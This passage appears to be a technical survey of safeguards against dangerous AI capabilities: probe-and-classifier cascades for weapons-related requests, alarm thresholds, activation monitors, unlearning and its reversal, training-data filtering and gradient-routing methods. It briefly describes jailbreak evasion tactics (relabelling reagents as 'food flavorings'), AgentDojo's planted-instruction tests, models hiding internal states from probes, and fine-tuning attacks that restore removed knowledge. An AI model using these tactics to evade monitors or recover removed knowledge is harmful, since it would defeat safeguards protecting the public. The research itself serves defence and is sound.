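The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. When an alarm goes off, the operator might log the request, send it to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer, refuse it, or stop an agent before it acts. During training, an alarm can also determine which weights an example updates. A false alarm that only triggers another automated check is much easier to accept than one that denies a scientist an answer.

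False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that the probe catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are true = 95 / 10,094 = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged users have done nothing wrong. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct.

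Checking the flagged requests again is usually easier than building such a precise probe. If a second classifier also catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 47 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. The second classifier has to examine only the 10,094 flagged requests instead of a million. These figures hold only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. If both tend to wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

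### Anthropic's probe as a first stage

Anthropic has tested this arrangement on real traffic. Its researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had reported in 2025 that linear probes could detect jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, and that they worked as the first stage of a two-stage system. The 2026 system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues puts a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

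final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never raises an alarm on the probe's score alone.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the model's answers together, because attackers had found ways to evade classifiers that read them separately. Some told the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless when read without the user's message.

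The probe improves the combined score partly because it makes different mistakes from the classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, the probe alone did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which was based on Haiku. The two classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than pairing the two classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

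The researchers ran the full system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real requests without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power that a single classifier would need to read every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added cost at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

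That summary also compares the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with 0.38 per cent for the first generation. However, an earlier two-stage system, with a small classifier instead of the probe, had already reduced the rate to 0.036 per cent. Replacing that classifier with the probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth but did not reduce refusals further.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. In the cascade without a probe, testers found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions.

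Anthropic also says internal probes are harder to fool than checks on the text, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The test of the complete system cannot confirm this, because it used a second classifier after the probe. The Gemini results suggest caution, because the probes there missed a larger share of the rewritten attacks than Flash did when it classified the text directly.

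### What an alarm justifies

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a probe gives useful alarms. Suppose that 6 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows at most 5 per cent false alarms has to be above every harmful case's score, so the monitor catches none of the harmful cases.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found almost exactly this in AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent reads material containing planted instructions. The monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would follow them. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms. The main monitor, which read only the last token, caught two. At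 a threshold meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms, the main monitor's false alarm rate on new cases was 18.7 per cent.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. If an agent gets ten attempts at a task and the monitor wrongly flags each safe attempt with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A 5 per cent rate measured on single attempts would therefore badly underestimate how many tasks a reviewer has to look at.

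Setting a strict threshold also requires a minimum number of safe cases. The strictest threshold that m safe cases can support is their highest score. For 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of future safe cases will exceed it, 0.95ᵐ must be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 59 cases. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 safe cases and therefore set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms because, without a threshold, it could not raise any alarms.

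Gao distinguishes three claims about a probe, each needing stronger evidence than the last. If the probe ranks new cases well, the property it tests for can be read from the activations. If it also beats a good predictor that sees the same text at the same point, reading the activations adds something to that predictor. Its alarms are valid only if a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within a set limit on new cases and still catches enough of the harmful ones. None of Gao's four test settings met the third standard.

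Two of the settings met the second condition. In one, the monitor detected high-stakes requests, and in the other it predicted whether a model would refuse. Combining activations with text raised the share of cases caught at the 5 per cent threshold from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes requests and from 61 to 72 per cent for refusals, so the monitors still missed more than a quarter of the cases in each setting. The agent tests used a single model with 7 billion weights, and Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so the results do not show how often monitors fail in general.

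An alarm therefore means only that this case scored higher than nearly all the safe cases used to set the threshold. The probability that it is harmful also depends on how common harmful cases are. Even a valid alarm is not evidence of a hidden intention, and it does not show that stopping the model would improve the outcome.

### How much the activations add to the text

The model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with the full text and the model's weights could compute them too. Gao expresses this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that once the input O is known, the activations A carry no further information about the outcome Y. A probe's advantage is practical, because it uses processing the model has already done that a simple text classifier would have to repeat.

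*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives one measure of that advantage. On prompts like those used for training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the words. On the second collection, the corresponding figures were 0.67 to 0.84 and 0.64, so much of the probes' lead was specific to the kind of prompt.

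In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour, or whether the same model's activations on a copy of the text are enough. In their main task, models judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

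The monitors were LoRA adapters that switched on only after the conversation had ended, so they could use its activations without affecting them. The researchers compared monitors that had the original activations with others trained and tested on altered copies of the conversation. One copy paraphrased the user's message, another put the whole exchange word for word into a single message, and a third added an instruction and then repeated the exchange unchanged.

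For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with either of the word-for-word copies and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across four models and a second task about planted instructions, the original activations always scored higher than the best copy, but by at most 0.014. A simple measure of how strongly the model had preferred its answer reached 0.92 to 0.96 without any adapter.

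The original activations helped more in cases where rewording the question changed whether the hint had made a difference. All the methods did worse on these cases, and the simple preference measure's performance fell by up to 0.275. The monitors with the original activations did best. An average over all cases would not show this advantage.

The small overall gap suggests that a developer who had stored only the text could replay it through the same model later and get a monitor almost as good. It does not mean that any text classifier would do as well, because the copies still went through that model. Oldfield and colleagues tested only answers with two options and no written reasoning, so the gap might differ for an agent working on a long task.

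### Information that is present and information that the model uses

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first used probes to find out what a network's activations encode, such as a word's part of speech. But the network may not use everything its activations encode.

Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the text mentions a virus, and the second is 1 if the user asks for laboratory instructions. Whether the model refuses depends only on how later layers use the second number. If most texts in the data that mention a virus also ask for instructions, a probe that reads the first number perfectly will predict refusals well, even though changing that number from 1 to 0 would not change any of them.

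The test for use is to make that kind of change and see whether the behaviour follows. The researcher takes two inputs that differ in the property, and replaces the first input's reading along the probe's direction u (of length 1) with the second input's reading r:

x′ = x + (r − x·u)u

If the model uses the information, its answer should shift towards the one it gives for the second input. Changes of the same size along random directions serve as a control and should not cause this shift. The swap of "spider" for "ant" was such a test, and it changed a model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

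As with ablation, a null result is weaker evidence, because a second copy of the information or a later layer may make up for the change. Repeating the swap across several layers and positions makes this less likely.

A monitor can be useful without passing this test. An operator who wants to detect requests about virology needs only a signal that reliably accompanies them, even if the model does not use that signal. But if the model does not use it, fine-tuning or an unusual prompt can change the signal and leave the dangerous behaviour intact. Models can also be trained to hide their internal states from probes, so a low score does not prove that the property is absent.

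## Confining knowledge to removable weights during pretraining

A monitor leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers usually try to remove it through unlearning, which means fine-tuning the finished model until it stops showing the knowledge. They can also act earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. This costs more, because correcting a mistake means training the model again. The main argument for acting earlier is that the knowledge so often returns after unlearning.

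### Why unlearning tends to come undone

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, needs a collection of target texts and a collection of retained texts. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it fine-tunes the model to minimize a weighted sum of two terms:

forget term = average of |h(l) − c·u|² over target tokens

retain term = average of |h(l) − h₀(l)|² over retained tokens

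Here h(l) is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer l, u is a random vector of length 1, c is a number that scales u, and h₀(l) is the original model's activation vector for the same token. The forget term pulls the activations for every token of a virology text towards the same meaningless vector, cu. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the result as a collapse, because later layers can no longer distinguish the tokens. The retain term keeps the activations on other texts close to h₀(l).

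Entropy maximization acts on the model's predictions instead. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives the quantity to maximize on target text as

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the possible next token y. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four probabilities of 0.25 have the maximum, 1.39. The method therefore trains the model to guess. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a version that also keeps the predictions on retained text close to those of the original model.

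Both methods set a target for what the model does with a virology text. Neither requires changing the weights that hold the virology knowledge, so a small change that scrambles the result is enough to meet the target. Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, call such a change a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact. If they are right, a little further training should remove the wrapper.

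*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 51.8 to 30.9 per cent, and fine-tuning on related text that did not directly contain the answers restored it to 48.1 per cent. The model's answers in its own words were still poor, scoring 2.24 compared with the original model's 5.92. The researchers then set the weights that RMU had corrupted to zero and fine-tuned again, which raised the score to 4.84. This suggests that RMU mainly blocked access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

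More recent tests also found that retraining brings back knowledge removed by RMU, but that some other methods resist this better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* retrained models on 80 per cent of the target data and tested them on the other 20 per cent, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the first part. Retraining raised the RMU model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks from 28.7 to 54.6 per cent. In another of the study's tests, combining RMU with two robustness techniques reduced the recovery from 23.1 points to 7.3. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also found a sharp rebound after standard RMU, whereas a model trained with a different unlearning objective and the paper's own update rule stayed close to one that had never seen the data. However, that attack retrained on only a tenth of the target data, and a determined attacker could use more.

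### Filtering the training data

The most direct alternative is to delete the target texts before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter that gives most documents only a quick check. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then check the rest and discard those it judged hazardous. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the key terms, 8.4 per cent of the total.

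The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to 300 million tokens of retraining as finished models to which the researchers had added safeguards. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous biology in it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

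Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using hazardous information in the prompt, which filtering cannot do. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two, although no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in its prompt.

Filtering depends on knowing which texts to delete. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. A more lenient setting would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones. Otherwise harmless and useful documents can also contain dangerous passages.

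It is less clear how much harm a few missed documents do. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, so they infer that larger models need ever more accurate filters. But attackers write these documents to affect the model, and a virology paper that the filter misses may have much less effect.

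### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed that the model should read the target texts but learn from them only in chosen places. Training computes gradients backwards, from the loss through the last layer to the first. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient along chosen connections by a number α, the mask, which depends on the text:

gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

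The sum runs over every part u that directly uses the output of v. An α of 1 gives ordinary training, 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative value trains the weights behind v in the opposite direction. The masks apply only during the backward pass, so they do not change the model's prediction for that text.

In an early demonstration, the researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California". Wherever it was the next token, they let gradients through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. Later, adding a fixed number to that entry made the model write about California. The tokens most closely aligned with the entry included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

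To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to the MLPs of some layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch. On target tokens, let the new neurons learn normally, but slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned trees or forests, about a fifth of the data. They labelled varying shares of these stories and treated the unlabelled ones like the rest of the data. Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did. With complete labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain, and routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for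 routing's general damage to the model. That damage grew with the amount of data routed.

A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing hardly changed when the researchers deleted those neurons, so the effect came from the routing.

### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues then trained a model with 0.7 billion weights on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, to which they added hazardous biology texts. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps, then retrained it on two of the biology texts for 20 steps. The table gives the rise in loss compared with the intact model:

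| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The deletion alone harmed performance on general text more than on biology. The harm was greater on biology only after the repair, when perplexity was about 20 per cent higher on the biology texts and 3 per cent higher on general text. The second row shows that the model had lost more than the 20 words.

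This is evidence that knowledge can be localized with very few labels, but a 20 per cent rise in perplexity leaves the model far from ignorant of virology, and the retraining was brief. The test also did not compare the model with a filtered one. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post in favour of the method, judged this result much weaker than that of O'Brien and colleagues, and argued that routing's main attraction is that it needs fewer labels.

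### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which moves the masks from the activations to the weights. Blocking a gradient at an activation changes the gradients of all the weights before it, which disrupts training. It also fails to stop the MLP's second matrix, W₂, from learning from target texts. The new version computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update.

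The developer begins by reserving a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target, and sorts the training texts into three groups. Texts go into the unlabelled group when nobody is sure what they contain, and this group can be by far the largest. Each group has its own rule:

| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
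| Labelled as target | On | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |
| Labelled as retained | Set to zero | Ordinary weights only |

The rule for retained texts trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero, which should therefore disrupt the network much less than the deletion did in the virology test.

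Ablation can also make a model appear to have lost more knowledge than it has. If ablation pushes the probability of certain words close to zero, the loss becomes very high, even though a trivial adjustment to those words' probabilities would lower it again. In their main comparisons, Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss, for both the ablated and the filtered models.

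### Removing Spanish

The first test used 1.2 billion tokens of the children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation, with Spanish as the target. The model had 64 million weights, and 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer were reserved for Spanish. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could hide a chosen share of the Spanish labels and test the effect.

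When missing labels let even a few Spanish stories through the filter, the loss on Spanish fell quickly. It fell much more slowly with Selective Gradient Masking. At every rate of missing labels, Selective Gradient Masking removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering or the original form of gradient routing.

The model was slightly worse at predicting English than the filtered models. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, it predicted English about as well as a filtered model 80 per cent of the way through training, but its loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter.

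Spanish is relatively easy to confine because many of its words never occur in English, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the biology a developer would want to keep.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test was closer to that problem. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own automatic topic classifier and included its natural errors. They again reserved one of 32 heads in each layer, and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology.

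To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and α and β are constants. The curve shows how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. A "compute penalty" of 40 per cent on medicine means that an ordinary model could match the altered one on medicine with 40 per cent less computation. All figures in the table are percentages:

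| Method | Biology (high is better) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (low is better) | General knowledge (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 or 6 |

The paper gives both 5 and 6 per cent for general knowledge. The filters have negative penalties there because the researchers kept the amount of training the same, so they trained the filtered models on more history and geography in place of the articles the filters removed.

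An ordinary model would need 5 per cent of its training computation to match the biology knowledge left by the weak filter, but only 1 per cent to match what Selective Gradient Masking left. Selective Gradient Masking also considerably damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, with a penalty more than five times that of the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues stress that their method removes more biology at any given level of retained knowledge. They base this on a comparison with filtered models at earlier points in training, which is a fair test of selectivity. But a developer with a fixed budget would finish training the filtered model, and so would have to choose between the results in the table.

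A repeat with "Military and Warfare" as the target gave much the same pattern.

### Relearning biology

The strongest result is how long the removal lasts. Shilov and colleagues' retraining test, described earlier, used a mixture that was half biology and half other text. The table shows how long each model took to match the ordinary model on biology:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
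| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn biology more slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models stopped early in training, when their loss on general knowledge was close to that of the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking. The masked model now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness explains at most a small part of its resistance to relearning. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, however, which suggests that some of the biology knowledge was only superficially removed.

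### Absorption

Routing can beat filtering even when both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues propose that this is due to absorption, the tendency of unlabelled target data to update the weights already specialised for the target.

A tiny model shows how this could work. Suppose that the correct output for a virology text is 1 and that the model's output is a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b a reserved one. With a squared error, the gradient for the ordinary weight is

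∂/∂a (1 − a − b)² = −2(1 − a − b)

If both weights start at 0, this gradient is −2. If labelled texts have already raised the reserved weight b to 0.9, the gradient is −0.2, so an unlabelled virology text changes the ordinary weight only a tenth as much. The change is smaller because the reserved weight already accounts for most of the prediction, leaving little error to correct.

This requires the reserved weights to be on while the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives target and retained texts separate MLPs and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through only the MLP for retained text, so it had to learn about trees. Deleting the target MLP then raised the loss on tree stories only when the labels were complete.

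There must also be enough reserved weights to store the target knowledge. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that training will otherwise store whatever doesn't fit in other weights.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a bilingual model trained with perfect labels. They ran English and Spanish stories through it without masks and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights. As expected if absorption occurs, Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved weights, and these weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

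The ordinary weights fit the prediction less well, because the two languages updated them almost equally strongly. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size, since updates of the same size may teach the model different amounts of Spanish. The measurement shows only that reserved weights attract Spanish once they have specialised, not how well they specialise when most labels are missing from the start.

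A second measurement does test missing labels. Shilov and colleagues define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked training

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7 per cent (965,000 out of 144 million). Leakage under filtering is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses.

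Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, the method would become more useful at the sizes where mislabelled data is most worrying. However, an eightfold increase is a short range for predicting how models thousands of times larger would behave.

Absorption helps against only some kinds of labelling error. Shilov and colleagues varied how many Spanish stories were left unlabelled and how many English stories were wrongly labelled as Spanish. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering unless every Spanish story was labelled, but it kept less English at most of the error rates tested. Its advantage over filtering is therefore greatest when a developer can find only some of the target texts and cares more about removing the capability than about a small loss elsewhere.

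### Small models and overlapping knowledge

These models are all much smaller than modern commercial ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) puts the largest earlier gradient routing experiment at 5 billion weights. Its own experiments go up to 32 billion, but they add adapters to models that others had already pretrained. Roland and colleagues, whose design uses several switchable modules, found that their method and a LoRA-based alternative both performed close to data filtering as models grew. Their method did better than the LoRA one when labels were incomplete, though they say this benefit needs further study.

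Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so the researchers relied on loss. They checked that the loss had risen across biology tokens in general and not just on a few extreme ones. But a higher loss on Wikipedia articles does not establish that a model would fail to help someone with a dangerous experiment. Hazardous virology also probably makes up far less of a normal training set than the 3.7 per cent in their experiment, so the reserved weights would have fewer labelled examples from which to specialise.

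Overlapping knowledge is a more basic problem because better methods may not solve it. Vaccine research overlaps with work on biological weapons, for example, and Cloud and colleagues add that a security researcher needs many of a hacker's skills. It may therefore be impossible to remove a harmful capability without damaging a useful one. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing could improve this tradeoff.

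Unlearning has the same difficulty. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that when the retained texts came from the same field as the target, RMU lowered the average WMDP score only from 54.7 to 44.8 per cent, which is well above chance. Adjusting the settings did not solve the problem.

Unlike filtering, routing produces both a full model and a restricted one from a single training run. The full model may perform poorly on the targeted subject, however. Before ablation, with its reserved weights on, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology. Shilov and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent by reserving four times as many neurons and letting biology texts also update the embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) and W₂. These changes also lowered the penalty after ablation from 99 to 88 per cent, so the restricted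 model kept more of the knowledge that the method was meant to remove.

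## Adding modules that can be switched on for some users

A developer may want a single model to have virology knowledge when a vetted laboratory uses it but not when anyone else does. Another customer may need cybersecurity knowledge but not virology. Roland and colleagues use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities a model should have for a given use.

Developers now often give users different levels of access by adding safeguards to a model that keeps all its knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* describes them as the same basic model, with extra safeguards on Fable. These safeguards classify each request and redirect unsafe ones to a less powerful model. Anyone who gets past them reaches the full model. Developers could instead give most users a weaker model, but Roland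 and colleagues point out that it would be worse at everything.

Filtering the training data would remove the knowledge itself, but each profile would need its own training run. Four restricted domains, each either present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles.

### A core with small modules beside it

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the software company AE Studio, published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method they developed with Anthropic. Every layer has one large MLP, the core, which is always on. The developer adds a much smaller MLP beside it for each restricted domain. The layer's output is the switched sum given earlier, so the virology laboratory gets the core's output plus the virology module's, and the public gets only the core's.

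An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called the design a gradient-routed mixture of experts. But it has no learned router choosing modules token by token. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules run and which weights learn:

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability p_cr, one module picked at random | Everything that runs |
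| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core with probability p_as |

The same rule applies to the other three domains. When training updates the core, it also updates the attention heads, the embeddings and the other weights that all the domains share.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights (the core) as frozen while the model learns from virology text. But in the main experiment p_as was 0.5, so the core also learned from about half of the virology batches. The isolation is deliberately partial because the core becomes more capable when it learns from more of the data.

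### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure nearly everything by the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each domain as training proceeds. For any other model, they find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss:

compute ratio = step at which the ordinary model reached this loss / step at which it reached its own final loss

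To find these steps, they fit a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1) and it trains for 10,000 steps. Its loss is 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. If GRAM has a loss of 4.27 on virology with the virology module off, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5.

In this example, a loss just 7 per cent higher halves the ratio, because the last half of training improves the loss only slightly. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that the model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, not that it has lost half its knowledge of virology. The best result is a ratio of at least 1 on everything the user should have access to and 0 on the rest.

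### Switching off story topics

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order, which were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions, and treated the other 44 as general text. They compared one GRAM model of 26 million weights with five filtered models. One filtered model was trained only on the general stories, and each of the other four was trained on the general stories plus one of the four topics.

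Roland and colleagues report that switching on the aliens module raised the ratio for alien stories from 0.69 to 0.99 and left the ratio for deadline stories at 0.61. The deadlines module has the same number of weights, so it serves as a matched control. Switching it on left the ratio for alien stories at 0.69. Only the module trained on a topic had much effect on the ratio for that topic.

The effect also showed in the text. One story began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. He met a small glowing alien when the aliens module was on, but saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

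Switching off the modules hardly removed some topics. With all of them off, the ratio for stories about bygone eras was still 0.90, the same as for the filtered model trained only on general stories. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from other stories, so neither method could remove the topic.

The researchers also used the stories to test the two probabilities. The table shows averages over the profiles, with p_cr at 0.5. In the last column, the researchers had briefly fine-tuned the models on the target topics:

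| Model | General stories | Retained topics | Target topics | Target topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p_as = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, p_as = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, p_as = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Letting the core learn from more of the target stories improved every capability, including those the developer wanted to remove. When the core learned from all of the target stories, switching off a module still had some effect, but fine-tuning undid most of it.

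The other probability, p_cr, controls how well the core works with and without a module. When it was 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all the modules off, but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general text. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on having a module, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79. Raising p_cr from 0 to 1 also made the modules less specialised, which lowered the ratio on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92.

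The separation weakened only modestly with more modules. The researchers increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, keeping their combined share of the training text at 20 per cent. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics, and ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 on target topics.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Each of the four restricted domains added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Three of the domains consisted mainly of scientific papers, and the fourth was code in the programming language Lisp. The researchers removed Lisp from the general data so that it could stand in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary papers in the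 same format as the restricted ones, so that a module could not appear useful just by learning that format.

Each module had 49 million weights. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers shortened GRAM's training so that it used no more computation than the ordinary model's. They also tested MaxEnt, a form of the entropy-maximizing unlearning described earlier, and LoRA adapters. As an attack, they fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from each target domain and kept the version that predicted it best:

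| Method | General text | Retained domains | Target domains | Target domains after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA (one model) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (five models) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM came close to filtering's results with one training run instead of five. Unlearning with MaxEnt reduced the target capability most, but the attack restored nearly all of it. GRAM resisted the attack well, though not quite as well as filtering. Its ratio rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering and LoRA, which is consistent with its core having learned from some of the target text.

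GRAM's advantage over filtering on retained domains is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues suggest that learning about one restricted domain helps with the others. But they also sampled the restricted texts three or four times as often when training GRAM, which could explain some of the advantage.

The averages hide large differences between domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM had a ratio of 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp therefore accounts for much of the apparent success. If each domain's ratio is about the same whichever other module is on, the ratio for virology with its module off follows from the overall average of 0.543:

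4 × 0.543 − (0.07 + 0.65 + 0.76) = 0.69

The same calculation gives about 0.65 for filtering. So with either method, the public version would predict virology papers as well as the ordinary model did about two thirds of the way through training. General text teaches the model a lot about predicting scientific papers, and educational web pages probably contain some virology too.

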